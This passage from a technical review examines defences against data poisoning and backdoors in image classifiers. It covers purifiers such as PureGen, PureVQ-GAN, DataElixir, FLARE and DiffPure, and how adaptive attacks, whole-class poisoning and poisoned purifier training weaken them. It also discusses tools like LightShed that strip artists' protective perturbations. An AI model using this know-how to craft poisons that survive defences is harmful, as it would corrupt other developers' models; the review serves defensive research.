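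A developer who didn't know the attack would have had no obvious way to choose between the JPEG settings. The purifiers have the same problem to some extent. The energy-based purifier usually runs for 150 steps, but here it needed 500 before retraining only the final layer and 1,000 before fine-tuning the whole network. Pooladzandi and colleagues chose these settings by searching over one poisoning scenario for each kind of training. They then reused them against other attacks, which is a fair test of how well the settings carry over, but they had seen some poisoned data when they chose them.

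With 10% of the fine-tuning set poisoned, the Bullseye Polytope attack flipped 46% of targets when there was no defence. It flipped none after either kind of purification or after JPEG compression at quality 50. When Bhat and colleagues retrained only the final layer, the attack flipped 93.75% of targets without a defence and none with the purifiers. Clean accuracy in this test rose from 83.6% to between 92% and 94%, because the poison had also been harming the classifier's ordinary performance.

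Bhat and colleagues claim state-of-the-art results against every backdoor and targeted attack they tried, but fine-tuning MobileNetV2 on Narcissus data is an exception. The attack success rate for the worst class was 5.4% with FRIENDS, compared with 18.9% with the energy-based purifier and 16.8% with diffusion. Accuracy was about one point higher with the energy-based purifier than with FRIENDS, and about four points higher with diffusion.

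### More varied pictures and more classes

On CINIC-10, Narcissus has a worst-class success rate of 92% against JPEG, about the same as with no defence, compared with 29% against the energy-based purifier and 8% against diffusion. The average success rates are 19%, 8% and 5%, respectively. This is the strongest result for diffusion purification, since its clean accuracy is less than two points below JPEG's (79.4% against 81.1%). The energy-based purifier has a clean accuracy of 82.4%.

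The comparison is less fair to JPEG than it looks. To save computing, Bhat and colleagues ran the rival defences on CINIC-10 with the settings that had done best on CIFAR-10. For JPEG against Narcissus, the setting was apparently quality 75. In every CIFAR-10 test where they made Narcissus harder to stop, stronger compression did much better than quality 75, so it might have narrowed the gap on CINIC-10 too.

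It is also unclear which images the purifiers were trained on. Bhat and colleagues say they trained their CINIC-10 purifiers on CIFAR-10, and Pooladzandi and colleagues say they trained theirs on CINIC-10's validation set, yet the two papers' results for energy-based purifiers match to two decimal places. If Bhat and colleagues' account is right, some overlap between the purifiers' training images and the poisoned ones is likely, because about a fifth of CINIC-10 comes from CIFAR-10.

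Longer training also made the poison more effective. With the energy-based purifier, Pooladzandi and colleagues found that the attack's success rate in the worst-affected class rose from 9% after 80 epochs to 29% after 200. Some of the pattern must therefore have survived purification, and the classifier learned more of it with each pass.

On Tiny ImageNet, Gradient Matching with 0.25% of the images poisoned succeeds in 26% of cases without a defence. Diffusion purification reduces this to 0% but also lowers clean accuracy from 65.2% to 50.5%. The energy-based purifier lets 2% of attacks through and keeps 63.3% accuracy, while JPEG lets 10% through and keeps 60.0%.

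This loss may come from the number of classes rather than the larger images. A Bullseye Polytope test on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes but only 32 × 32 pixels, gave almost the same drop. Accuracy fell from 70.1% to 54.5% with diffusion and to 65.0% with the energy-based purifier, although the diffusion setting was stronger, at 125 steps instead of 75. Bhat and colleagues note that the energy-based purifier preserves accuracy better when there are many classes. This is probably because telling similar classes apart depends on small details, which the diffusion purifier replaces with generic ones. If so, ten-class benchmarks understate how much accuracy a foundation model would lose, since it has to make far more than 200 distinctions.

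### When the poison is stronger

Bhat and colleagues also strengthened the Narcissus attack on CIFAR-10 by doubling the perturbation budget to 16/255 and increasing the poisoned share of the training set from 1% to 10%. Because a Narcissus attacker alters only one class, 10% means all 5,000 training images of that class.

| Narcissus setting | No defence | JPEG, quality 25 | Diffusion | Energy-based | Best combination |
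|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255, 1% poisoned | 40% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 8/255, 10% poisoned | 96% | 17% | 6% | 52% | 4% |
| 16/255, 1% poisoned | 84% | 12% | 5% | 7% | 5% |
| 16/255, 10% poisoned | 99% | 79% | 69% | 78% | 54% |

These are average attack success rates. With either change alone, the diffusion purifier still works and clearly beats JPEG. The energy-based purifier works against the larger perturbation but not the larger share, where the success rate in its worst class is almost 100%. Every defence fails when both changes apply, and the diffusion purifier's 69% is hardly better than FRIENDS's 71%.

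The poisoned share matters so much because at 10% the training set contains no clean examples of the target class. Any of the pattern that survives purification then appears in every picture with that label, and the classifier will learn even a weak signal if it is perfectly consistent. The undefended models appear to have learned the pattern this way. Their clean accuracy fell from about 94% to 85%, roughly what a classifier would lose if it could no longer recognise one of its ten classes without the trigger. This also fits the divergence calculation for Gaussian noise, in which the two changes together make the total divergence forty times as large.

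An outsider is unlikely to control every example of a class in a web-scale dataset. But a supplier of fine-tuning data could, and so could someone who poisons a rare subject that only a few pages cover.

The best combination in the table alternates between the two purifiers, running 10 Langevin steps and then 50 diffusion steps, five times over. In the hardest case, attacks still succeed 54% of the time on average and 81% of the time for the worst class. At 16/255 and 1%, the variant that purifies only the least natural-looking half of the images has about the same attack success as purifying everything with diffusion (6% against 5%) and higher clean accuracy (90.5% against 86.2%).

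Bhat and colleagues left these combinations out of their core results because finding good settings for them required an extensive search. They ran the search on Narcissus itself, so the figures show how well the method can work against an attack the defender already has. Defending against such an attack is considerably easier than providing the universal protection they propose.

### Purifiers that learned from unlike images

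A developer would rarely have a clean dataset that resembles the suspect one, so it matters whether the purifier needs similar training pictures. Bhat and colleagues trained purifiers on pictures of pets, aircraft, office objects, food, textures, faces and flowers, and tested each on CIFAR-10 against the Narcissus attack. They measured each set's distance from CIFAR-10 by comparing the statistics of features that a standard network extracts. The distance was 17 for the ImageNet pictures used in the main tests, 107 for food and 152 for flowers.

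Attack success stayed low throughout. For diffusion purifiers, it was 1.7% after training on food and 1.8% after training on office objects, compared with 1.6% in the main test. Clean accuracy fell more, from 91.0% to 88.4% and 87.3% respectively. The energy-based purifier lost only a little accuracy, even when trained on faces or flowers.

They also tried two diffusion models that other people had published, one trained on butterflies and the other on anime drawings. The anime model did about as well as the purifier from the main tests, with 1.5% attack success and 90.9% accuracy. (Using a stranger's model has its own risk, as the researchers point out, since nobody knows whether its training data were clean.)

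This is good news for practical use, and it suggests how purification works on these images. A model trained only on butterflies has learned nothing specific to trucks, so it must be removing the pattern using regularities common to all images, such as how smoothly neighbouring pixels usually vary and what an edge looks like. That would also explain why JPEG, which relies on similar regularities without learning them, competes so well on the easier tests.

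Bhat and colleagues also poisoned the purifier's own training data in some experiments and found little harm, except to the energy-based purifier at 16/255.

### A purifier with a fixed codebook

*PUREVQ-GAN* (Branch, Pooladzandi and colleagues, 2025) replaces the many small steps of PureGen with a single pass through a different kind of generative model. An encoder network first turns the image into an 8 × 8 grid of vectors, each describing roughly one patch of 4 × 4 pixels. The purifier then swaps each vector for the nearest entry in a codebook of 512 prototypes, learned during training and fixed afterwards. A decoder redraws the picture from the prototypes alone. During training, a second network learns to distinguish the redrawn pictures from real ones, which pushes the decoder towards sharp, realistic output.

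The codebook limits each patch to one of 512 prototypes, a choice that takes 9 bits, so the 64-patch image is reduced from 24,576 bits to 576, about one forty-third of the original. If a perturbation is too weak to change the nearest prototype in any patch, the decoder produces exactly the same picture as it would for the clean image. This removes the poison completely, which neither PureGen purifier can do.

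Branch and colleagues argue that an attacker cannot precisely control which prototypes the purifier selects. This holds for attackers who ignore the codebook. But some patches will lie close to the boundary between two prototypes, where a tiny change can switch the selection, and an attacker who knew the encoder could look for them. None of the three existing attacks used in the experiments tries this.

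On CIFAR-10, the codebook purifier reduced attack success to 0% for Gradient Matching and Bullseye Polytope and to 1.64% for Narcissus. Clean accuracy in the Narcissus test was 94.6%, compared with 94.9% for the undefended classifier. Even a codebook of 64 entries reduced attack success to nearly zero. Larger codebooks mainly improved accuracy, with little gain beyond 512 entries. Without the second network, the defence still worked, but the purified images were blurry and accuracy dropped.

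Unlike PureGen, this method also purifies the test images, which makes the Narcissus result hard to interpret. Narcissus needs its trigger in the test image as well as in the training data, so if the purifier strips the trigger from the test image, even a backdoored classifier will give the right answer. The 1.64% could therefore come from cleaner training data, cleaner test inputs or both. Branch and colleagues don't report runs that purify only the training images or only the test images, which would have separated the two effects.

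A company that runs its own model can purify every input. But once it publishes the model for others to download, it cannot control what they feed in, and only the purified training data still protects those users.

Purifying the test images may also account for some of the gain in accuracy. PureGen's classifiers are trained on purified images and tested on unpurified ones, so the training and test data differ slightly, whereas here both are purified. The codebook purifier was also trained on the same poisoned CIFAR-10 set that it later purified, which should help it reconstruct those images faithfully. Branch and colleagues describe this as the PureGen protocol, but the purifiers in PureGen's main results were trained on other images. Bhat and colleagues called training on clean CIFAR-10 a "cheating" baseline for this reason. The lead of nearly two points over the energy-based purifier therefore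 doesn't come from a like-for-like comparison.

The reported image quality is also surprisingly high for a 576-bit description. Branch and colleagues give an average signal-to-noise ratio above 40 decibels, which means a typical error below 1% of the full colour range. The attacker can change every colour value by up to 3%, so a purified image this close to its poisoned version would still contain at least two thirds of a full-strength perturbation. The average covers mostly clean images, so the purifier may make larger corrections to the poisoned ones, but the average isn't evidence that it does.

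### Replication and larger images

PureGen, PureEBM and PureVQ-GAN come from largely the same researchers. The figures for rival defences in PureVQ-GAN are identical to those in PureGen, which suggests that the team reused them instead of rerunning the tests. A limited search of papers up to October 2026 found no independent rerun of PureGen and no test of purified training data against these three attacks on images larger than 64 × 64 pixels.

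Researchers still use the same attacks to test other defences. *SAGE* (2026) describes a filter that compares each training image with a small set of examples verified as clean or poisoned. On CIFAR-10, it held Gradient Matching and Bullseye Polytope to at most 5% success and found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images on average. Against Gradient Matching, it dropped fewer than 900 images, so more than 98% of the dataset stayed unchanged. Attacks succeed slightly less often against PureGen, but it alters every image. Unlike a purifier, however, the filter needs a few known examples of the poison. It was also much weaker on Tiny ImageNet, where it found 126 of 250 poisoned images and reduced Bullseye Polytope's success rate from 30% to 10%.

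Results on thumbnails are not a safe guide to ordinary photographs, because larger images have two main effects on purification, and these oppose each other. A picture of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size for large vision models, has 49 times as many colour values as a CIFAR-10 image. With the same perturbation budget per value, the divergence at diffusion step 75 therefore rises from 93 nats to more than 4,500, so far more of a perturbation could survive the added noise. But neighbouring pixels in a larger photograph are also more alike, so a denoiser can predict the clean picture more accurately.

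The closest available evidence concerns stored images that a model consults when answering, rather than training data. *Poisoned-MRAG* (2025) attacks a system that answers questions about a picture by first looking up similar images and their descriptions in a knowledge base. The researchers tested a defence that purified all 335,135 images in the knowledge base with a diffusion-based method. This reduced the success rate of the attack that relied on faint perturbations by about 65 percentage points, so purification largely worked on realistic photographs. But it also lowered the system's accuracy from 82% to 70% when there was no attack, a loss close to that on Tiny ImageNet.

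## Image tests with visible triggers, wrong labels and protective perturbations

The poisons in the PureGen tests had correct labels and only faint changes to the pixels. In many backdoor attacks, by contrast, the attacker stamps a visible pattern on images of any class and changes their labels to a single target class. Purifying only the pixels would leave those labels wrong.

### Using a purifier to find the poison

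Zhou, Lv and colleagues (2023) built *DataElixir*, a system that corrects labels as well as images. They first train an ordinary classifier on the suspect dataset, so the classifier learns the backdoor too. The system then works in four stages.

1. A diffusion model noises each training image to step 150 and denoises it, five times in a row. The system keeps the last ten images of each denoising run, which gives 50 versions of every picture, and the backdoored classifier labels them all.
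2. The system looks for labels that change. Suppose a picture of a bird carries a white square and the label "airplane". The classifier calls it an airplane while the square is there and a bird once the square has gone. An image counts as anomalous if the second most common label appears at least five times, or if the versions agree on a label other than the given one.
3. Denoising also damages some clean images enough to change their labels. The system therefore groups the anomalous images by their given label and looks for a group that is unusually large and has unusually mixed predictions. The attacker's target label should stand out, because the images behind it come from many classes.
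4. The system replaces only the anomalous images that carry the target label. It picks a version that differs a lot from the original and gives it a new label. If the 50 versions disagree about the label, a second classifier, trained on the data cleaned so far, helps to decide.

Each image goes through 750 denoising steps, ten times as many as in a typical PureGen run. So much denoising would ruin many images, but training uses the original versions of most of them.

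Zhou and colleagues tested nine attacks, usually poisoning 10% of the images. The triggers included a small square in the corner, a cartoon blended over the whole picture and a slight warping of the image. One dataset, LFW, consists of portraits at 224 × 224 pixels.

| Dataset | Attacks | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, DataElixir | Clean accuracy, undefended | Clean accuracy, DataElixir |
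|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 97.4% | 1.5% | 93.1% | 93.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 7 | 97.6% | 0.8% | 64.8% | 65.7% |
| LFW (62 people) | 4 | 96.7% | 0.4% | 94.2% | 94.2% |

These are good results for poisons that a faint-noise purifier was not designed to handle, but they depend on a well-matched diffusion model. The one used for CIFAR-10 was trained on CIFAR-10 itself. When the team used a model trained on faces instead, attack success on CIFAR-10 stayed below 1.4%, but accuracy fell to about 90%.

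Attack success was 63 points higher with a simpler method of choosing the new labels. But the new labels are often wrong when there are many classes. After purification, an average of 5% of all labels in Tiny ImageNet were incorrect. Missed poison and false alarms account for only about 0.4 points of this, so nearly half of the poisoned images must have received a new label that was also wrong. Relabelling still defeats the backdoor, since the new label is rarely the attacker's, but it leaves the developer with thousands of mislabelled pictures.

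The system is also poorly suited to clean-label poison. Zhou and colleagues count a poisoned image as found when the system changes its label, and they report finding 92.8% of the images in a clean-label attack. Those labels were already correct, so the system apparently replaced them with wrong ones, although attack success still fell to 1.9%.

### Dropping the poison instead

Hou, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *FLARE*, also call their method purification, but it is a filter. They attribute the failures of earlier filters to a shared assumption that the backdoor is easier to learn than ordinary features, such as the shape of a bird. Some of those filters look for images that a model learns unusually fast. Others look for images in which one small region determines the predicted label, or whose predicted label stays the same despite heavy changes to the image or the model.

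The assumption usually holds when every triggered image has the same target label, because the model only has to learn that a white square means "airplane". But in an all-to-all attack, the attacker relabels each triggered image as the next class, so a bird is labelled "cat" and a cat is labelled "deer". The model must recognise the bird before it can apply the rule. In an untargeted attack, the attacker assigns labels at random, so the model has no consistent label to learn.

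Hou and colleagues tracked how models learned these backdoors on CIFAR-10. With a single target label, attack success approached 100% within the first ten epochs. It lagged behind clean accuracy in the all-to-all attacks and came close to zero in the untargeted attacks. Five existing filters often found nearly all the poison in single-target attacks, but never more than 35% of it in all-to-all or untargeted attacks.

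FLARE looks for traces of the trigger throughout a network trained on the suspect data. For each image, it records the most unusual activation in every feature map (the output of one of the network's learned pattern detectors). It then clusters the images into two groups and drops the more cohesive one, since images with the same trigger resemble one another in a way that natural images do not. FLARE leaves out some of the last layers, where the ordinary classes would form their own clusters.

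FLARE found more than 95% of the poisoned images in 21 of 22 attacks on CIFAR-10. In the other, an untargeted warping attack, it found 81%. It dropped at most 0.3% of the clean images. After retraining, the attack success rate was close to that of a model trained on clean data. In a few cases the rate was high for both models, because some triggers distort an image so much that even a clean model gets it wrong.

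DataElixir would probably perform poorly against all-to-all attacks. If an attack targets every class equally, no label stands out in the third stage, and the system may classify the dataset as clean. This remains a prediction, because Zhou and colleagues tested at most three target labels at once, and Hou and colleagues did not include DataElixir in their comparison.

Dropping mislabelled images seems better than recovering them whenever the developer has plenty of data. After FLARE removed the images stamped with a white square, a tenth of CIFAR-10, the retrained classifier reached 94.0% accuracy, compared with 94.2% for one trained on the full clean dataset. Recovering those images could hardly have raised accuracy by more than the 0.2-point difference, and recovering images on Tiny ImageNet would have added many wrong labels.

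Filtering compares less favourably with purification when the attacker has poisoned a whole class. In one of Hou and colleagues' tests, where a clean-label attack poisoned 10% of the dataset, FLARE found every poisoned image and dropped no clean ones, but the retrained classifier's accuracy was only 84.6%. A tenth of CIFAR-10 is one entire class, so the filter left the classifier with no examples of that class. A purifier would have kept those images but would have had to remove the pattern very thoroughly. When Narcissus covered a whole class, diffusion purification did this only at the smaller of the two perturbation budgets.

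Neither approach transfers easily to web-scale pretraining. Both need a classifier with a fixed list of classes or something close to it, whereas captions are free text. Both also need enough poisoned images to form a recognisable group. Hou and colleagues tested poison rates down to 2%, and Zhou and colleagues down to 1%, but Carlini and colleagues' attack needed a far smaller share of the data.

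### When every image is poisoned

An availability attack usually perturbs the whole dataset, so filtering out the perturbed images would leave nothing to train on. The perturbations give the model a shortcut, a pattern that makes the label easier to predict than the picture's content does. The model learns the shortcut and then fails on ordinary images.

Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2023), in *The Devil's Advocate*, introduced Avatar, the diffusion purifier with which Bhat and colleagues compared their method. They tested Avatar against seven attacks on CIFAR-10 and most of these on three other datasets, including SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and ImageNet-100, which contains 100 classes of photographs at 224 × 224 pixels.

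| Dataset | Accuracy on clean data | Poisoned, undefended | Poisoned, then purified with Avatar |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.5% | 8–25% | 86–92% |
| SVHN | 96.3% | 7–66% | 84–94% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.0% | 1–14% | 59–66% |
| ImageNet-100 | 80.1% | 2–75% | 40–77% |

Against NTGA, the attack that Bhat and colleagues used, Avatar raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 11.5% to 88.0%. Most of the remaining accuracy loss comes from purification itself, since a classifier trained on purified clean images reached only 90.2%. JPEG compression gave between 69% and 85%, depending on the attack, which was 5 to 17 points lower than Avatar.

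The results on ImageNet-100 are less consistent, but they matter more for foundation models because its images are a realistic size. Purification restored accuracy to 73% and 77% against two attacks that had cut it below 10%. Against a third, which had been strengthened to withstand adversarial training, accuracy rose only from 13% to 40%. With NTGA, which had barely harmed the undefended classifier, purification lowered accuracy from 75% to 71%.

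Wang and colleagues object that Avatar needs a diffusion model trained on many clean images similar to the poisoned ones, which a victim may not have. This objection is only partly fair, because Dolatabadi and colleagues also purified CIFAR-10 with a model trained on shrunken ImageNet photographs, and accuracy fell by less than three points. But there may be no such substitute for specialised images such as medical scans.

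In their own system, ECLIPSE, Wang and colleagues assume the defender has clean images amounting to 4% of the training set, or 2,000 for CIFAR-10. They train a diffusion model on these images and follow it with the correction step of random greyscale and a little noise. They tested the parts separately against eight attacks.

| Treatment of the training images | Average accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
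| None | 27.3% |
| Diffusion purifier alone | 60.2% |
| Greyscale and noise, no purifier | 70.5% |
| JPEG compression | 79.3% |
| Purifier, greyscale and noise | 83.8% |

With so few clean images, the diffusion model alone did worse than two simple image operations. The complete system did best, but it beat JPEG by less than five points. On clean CIFAR-10 data, the complete system lowered accuracy by an average of 4.6 points across five classifiers, about half as much as JPEG did.

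The team also ran a smaller test on ImageNet with three attacks. ResNet-18 classifiers averaged 60.4% with ECLIPSE and 60.5% with JPEG, so the generative model gave no advantage over JPEG against the poison in this test. ECLIPSE preserved more accuracy on clean images, particularly with a larger classifier.

Wang and colleagues, who list Avatar as a competitor, report much lower accuracy for it than Dolatabadi and colleagues did. Against one common attack, they report 27%, compared with the original 91%. Their results for Avatar are the same as those for ECLIPSE's diffusion model alone on every attack, so they evidently ran Avatar with the purifier trained on 2,000 images. The comparison shows how much purification depends on the purifier's training data, but it is not a fair test of Avatar as designed.

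More clean data did not always help ECLIPSE. When Wang and colleagues doubled the clean set from 4% to 8%, accuracy against an attack called SEP fell from 83% to 66%. They had noticed that the SEP perturbations left after diffusion closely resembled the features of the images themselves. A better-trained purifier may restore such detail more faithfully, including the poison. They did not test this explanation, and they had chosen their other settings using the 4% set.

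A developer might not want to purify data by default, because purification can lower accuracy. One attack, designed to defeat adversarial training, did little harm to an ordinary classifier, which reached 86.6% accuracy when trained on the poisoned data. After ECLIPSE purified the data, accuracy was 77.2%.

### The same perturbations as protection

Wang and colleagues describe nearly the same procedure as Dolatabadi and colleagues, but the two teams treat opposite parties as the attacker. For Wang and colleagues, the attacker is the person who perturbs the images, and the victim is the company training a model. For Dolatabadi and colleagues, people perturb their own photographs before posting them, and the attacker is a company that collects the photographs without consent and purifies them.

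Dolatabadi and colleagues tested protective perturbations on a face-recognition dataset of 10,572 people, perturbing the pictures of 50 of them with a budget of 16/255. They then purified the pictures with a diffusion model trained on a different set of faces. After purification, the system could again recognise the 50 people under three of the four kinds of perturbation. The fourth still prevented recognition, but it left visible patches that few people would accept in photographs they want to share.

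Dolatabadi and colleagues conclude that no imperceptible perturbation can protect a picture, and they support this with a theorem. The theorem limits how far a purified image can be from the clean original when the amount of noise is between a lower and an upper bound. But some amount of noise can meet both bounds only if the limit on the squared error is at least 5.6 per colour value. With pixels scaled from −1 to 1, the squared difference between two images can never exceed 4 per value, so the theorem does not rule out any output. Their conclusion therefore rests on experiments, in which existing perturbations failed against a purifier they were not designed to resist.

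These tests used classifiers, but artists mostly worry about image generators. Two free tools, Nightshade and Glaze, target generators. Nightshade makes a model confuse one subject with another. Glaze makes it harder for a model to learn an artist's style, according to the University of Cambridge (2025). Together, the tools have been downloaded more than 8.8 million times, according to the LightShed project's website.

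*LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) is the strongest evidence so far that protective perturbations can fail. The system recognises protected images and removes the perturbation, making them usable for training again. According to the University of Cambridge, it detected Nightshade images with 99.98% accuracy. Foerster warns that artists who use tools like Nightshade still risk having their work used without consent. The team says it published the method to show that artists need better protection, which it wants to help develop.

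*Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) reports a similar result for six tools meant to stop people from editing a picture with a generative model. Purification largely neutralised them, although blocking an edit is a different task from spoiling a training run. A developer might not need to purify at all. *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (2025) proposes hardening the encoder, the network that converts pictures into the compact form a generator works on. Its tests included fine-tuning a generator on 10,000 images, some treated with Nightshade.

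It is still reasonable to use the protective tools. LightShed learned from published examples of perturbations, so a new tool might work until somebody collects examples of its output. Perturbations can also still affect models whose developers don't clean their training data. Protection can be worthwhile even if all it does is make copying more expensive.

But a developer who has downloaded a picture can keep it until a better purifier appears, and the artist cannot update that copy, as Dolatabadi and colleagues also point out. A company that purified all its data as a precaution, as Bhat and colleagues recommend, could even remove the protective perturbations from artists' work without knowing they were there.

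A developer with a detector as accurate as LightShed's could filter out the protected pictures, which would keep the poison out of the model and respect the artists' wish not to have their work used for training. Purification also keeps the poison out, but it returns the artists' work to the training set.

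## Tests in which the attacker knows or has corrupted the purifier

Nearly all the poisons in the image tests came from attackers who had not planned for a purifier. Narcissus and Gradient Matching, for example, are older than PureGen and were designed for ordinary training. An adaptive attacker knows the defence, so they can discard every pattern it removes and keep searching for one it leaves in place. According to *Keep It Real* (2025), research on attacked images has shown that defences often look stronger than they are if nobody has tested them against a strong, tailored attack.

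Filters for training data were tested this way early on. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, studied filters that drop anomalous items, such as those far from their neighbours or with a high training loss. These filters stopped the attacks of the time. The researchers then designed attacks in which every poisoned item had to look ordinary enough to pass, and placed the items close together so that each looked normal beside the others. With 3% of the data poisoned, a simple spam classifier's error rate rose from 3% to 24%, and a film-review classifier's from 12% to 29%.

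### Four years of attacks on DiffPure

Purifiers have been tested longest in their original use, cleaning the inputs to a trained classifier. Nie and colleagues presented the diffusion purifier DiffPure in 2022, and other researchers have been attacking it ever since. They measure robust accuracy, the share of test images that the purifier and classifier together still classify correctly after the attack. On CIFAR-10, the usual perturbation budget is 8/255.

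An efficient attacker needs to know how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's output. Software can compute these effects, called gradients, by working backwards through the network, but it normally has to store every intermediate result. DiffPure runs a large network about a hundred times before the classifier starts, and storing all the results takes far too much memory, so early attackers approximated the gradients. The crudest method works backwards as if the purifier returned every image unchanged. Nie and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 81.4% with this method and 70.6% with a better approximation, which they used for their main results.

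Their evaluation was therefore already adaptive, but later attacks were much stronger. *DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) saved memory by recomputing intermediate results when needed, and added a second objective that makes the purifier's restoration deviate from its intended path. *ADBM* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024) and *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) computed full gradients and averaged them over 20 random purifications at each attack step.

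| Evaluation of DiffPure on CIFAR-10 | Gradients used by the attacker | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, simplest attack | Ignore the purifier's changes | 81.4% |
| Nie and colleagues, main result | Approximate | 70.6% |
| Kang and colleagues | Recomputed, with a second objective | 46.9% |
| Li and colleagues (*ADBM*) | Full, averaged over 20 purifications | 45.8% |
| Du and colleagues | Full, averaged over 20 purifications | 42.8% |

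Most of these evaluations used about 500 images, so differences of a few points mean little. The overall fall is much larger and reverses a main claim from 2022. Nie and colleagues had reported that DiffPure scored five points higher than the best comparable adversarially trained classifier, which scored 65.2%. By the later figures, DiffPure is about 20 points behind. The pattern on ImageNet is similar. With a ResNet-50 classifier and a budget of 4/255, Nie and colleagues reported 40.9%, Kang and colleagues 28.1%, and Du and colleagues 22% on a sample of 100 images.

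Errors in evaluation can also make an attack look stronger than it is. Because purification is random, the same attacked image may fool the classifier on one run but not the next. When Du and colleagues ran one attack three times on 60 images and purified each image once, robust accuracy varied between 48% and 58%. They also reran DiffAttack, purified each attacked image 50 times and used the average prediction. DiffPure's robust accuracy was then 61.6%, compared with the 46.9% that Kang and colleagues had reported. Much of the drop in 2023 may therefore have come from the scoring, although attacks with full gradients have since produced a drop of about that size.

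The right way to score a randomised defence also depends on how many times the attacker can try. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, note that testing each input once understates the risk when an attacker can resubmit it. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, counted an attack as successful if any of several purifications failed, and robust accuracy fell below 17.2%. They then replaced the per-pixel limit with a measure of how similar two pictures look to a person. This allowed smooth changes across neighbouring pixels, and they report that robust accuracy fell to about zero.

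*TARO* (2026) found the same for two standard diffusion purifiers, which kept 0.0% on CIFAR-10 under this attack. The result fits the earlier finding that smooth patterns stay recognisable under noise for longer than speckled ones. *TARO*'s own purifier held up much better, but its designers ran that test, and DiffPure also did well when its designers tested it.

Energy-based purifiers have fared even worse. Du and colleagues attacked one from 2021 that runs 1,500 Langevin steps and had a reported robust accuracy of 54.9%. Its activation function, the simple formula that each unit of the network applies, made gradients unreliable, so they retrained the purifier with a smoother one. The retrained purifier's robust accuracy was 49.8% under the older kind of attack, nearly as high as the original's, but 6.1% under an attack with full gradients. PureGen's energy-based purifier is probably closely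 related, since Bhat and colleagues thank both Du and Hill for help with the underlying code.

### How far the record applies to training data

The attackers in the table didn't know the purifier's random noise, so they looked for changes that would work on average over many draws. A poisoner can do the same, even though they must publish the poisoned image before the developer draws the noise.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, gave the attacker every random number that the purifier would use. Diffusion purifiers lost most of their robustness in this test, but kept a good part of it when some of the random numbers stayed hidden from the attacker. Liu and colleagues conclude that these purifiers work mainly by making the best direction of attack hard to find, and that they can be weak at removing perturbations.

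This is a worse sign for training data than for test inputs. Randomness protects a single test image because the attacker gets only one draw. But a poisoner can alter hundreds of images, and the evidence of the poison adds up across them, as in the calculation for Gaussian noise.

Perturbations that survive purification also matter more in training than at test time. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) maps how purifiers respond to small changes in an image. The maps suggest that purification mostly smooths a perturbation into a weaker, more consistent one and rarely restores the original image. The remaining perturbation may be too weak to change a model's answer at test time but can still be strong enough to poison a training set, as it apparently was when the Narcissus attack was applied to a whole class.

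Poisoners also have time to test their attacks before releasing them. If the purifier is public, they can run candidate poisons through it, train small classifiers on the results and publish only the images that still work. PureGen doesn't purify test images, so a backdoor attacker can later present the trigger at full strength.

The main obstacle for a poisoner is the training run. Unlike a test-time attacker, who works against a finished classifier, a poisoner has to influence one that hasn't been trained yet, without knowing its starting weights, the order of the data or most of the other images. Du and colleagues report that 100 attack steps against a purifier and a fixed classifier can take several days. Computing exact gradients through a whole training run as well would take far longer.

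Existing poisoning methods avoid this problem with shortcuts, such as patterns that many networks treat as typical of a class, and an attacker could add a purifier to the same procedure. Hong and colleagues' certificate also left open whether these shortcuts are accurate enough to beat a good purifier.

Two conclusions from the ordinary benchmarks could change under adaptive attacks. The first is that purifiers can be trained on almost any images, even photographs of food. In a test-time attack that used full gradients, Du and colleagues' diffusion purifier had a robust accuracy of 7.7% when trained on food photographs, 35.5% when trained on CIFAR-10 and 37.9% when trained on CINIC-10. A purifier trained on images unlike those it purifies may therefore be good enough only against attackers who don't take it into account.

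JPEG compression does nearly as well as a generative model. However, an informed attacker would probably find JPEG easier to beat. *Shared Vulnerabilities* finds that compression and blurring change an image so little that even the crudest approximation of their gradients works well. The same approximation fails on diffusion purifiers, which make larger and more structured changes. This might justify the extra computation a generative purifier needs, but a fair comparison would have to test each defence against poisons adapted to it.

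### The adaptive test of PureGen

Bhat and colleagues ran one adaptive poisoning test. They built an energy-based model into the procedure that creates Narcissus patterns, so that the procedure could account for how Langevin updates would change the image. They tried this in three ways and report almost no loss of protection in any. The new patterns were more effective than ordinary Narcissus patterns, presumably mainly against undefended classifiers, since the purifier still stopped them.

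This is the best evidence so far that purified training data can withstand an informed attacker, and the fact that the attack took gradients through the purifier instead of ignoring it strengthens it. But the test covers a single attack, adapted to only one of the two kinds of purifier, and the defence's own designers ran it. An adaptive attack may fail because it is weak rather than because the defence is strong. The older energy-based purifier's 54.9% also came from an adaptive attack, and the figure stood only until somebody computed better gradients.

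No outside group appears to have published an adaptive poisoning test of PureGen, and Branch and colleagues did not run one on their codebook purifier.

Bhat and colleagues say that attacks on training data don't typically assume knowledge of the defence. This is a fair account of the research literature, but a developer can't safely assume that an attacker won't know the defence. The PureGen code is public, and a company that recommends or sells a purified dataset will probably say how it purified the images. Keeping the purifier secret would help a little, but an attacker could still train a similar one and hope that poison made to survive it would also survive the original.

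### Purifiers trained on poisoned images

An attacker who cannot beat the purifier might try to corrupt it by poisoning its training data. Bhat and colleagues trained purifiers on images in which every class carried its own Narcissus pattern, then used them on classifier data poisoned with Narcissus. The table gives the results for an attack with a budget of 16/255 on the classifier's data.

| Purifier | Poison in the purifier's training images | Average attack success | Worst class | Clean accuracy |
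|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | None | 4.6% | 12.9% | 90.3% |
| Diffusion | 8/255 | 4.8% | 10.5% | 85.2% |
| Diffusion | 16/255 | 2.9% | 6.1% | 83.7% |
| Energy-based | None | 8.7% | 23.1% | 88.2% |
| Energy-based | 8/255 | 5.4% | 12.1% | 87.6% |
| Energy-based | 16/255 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 85.6% |

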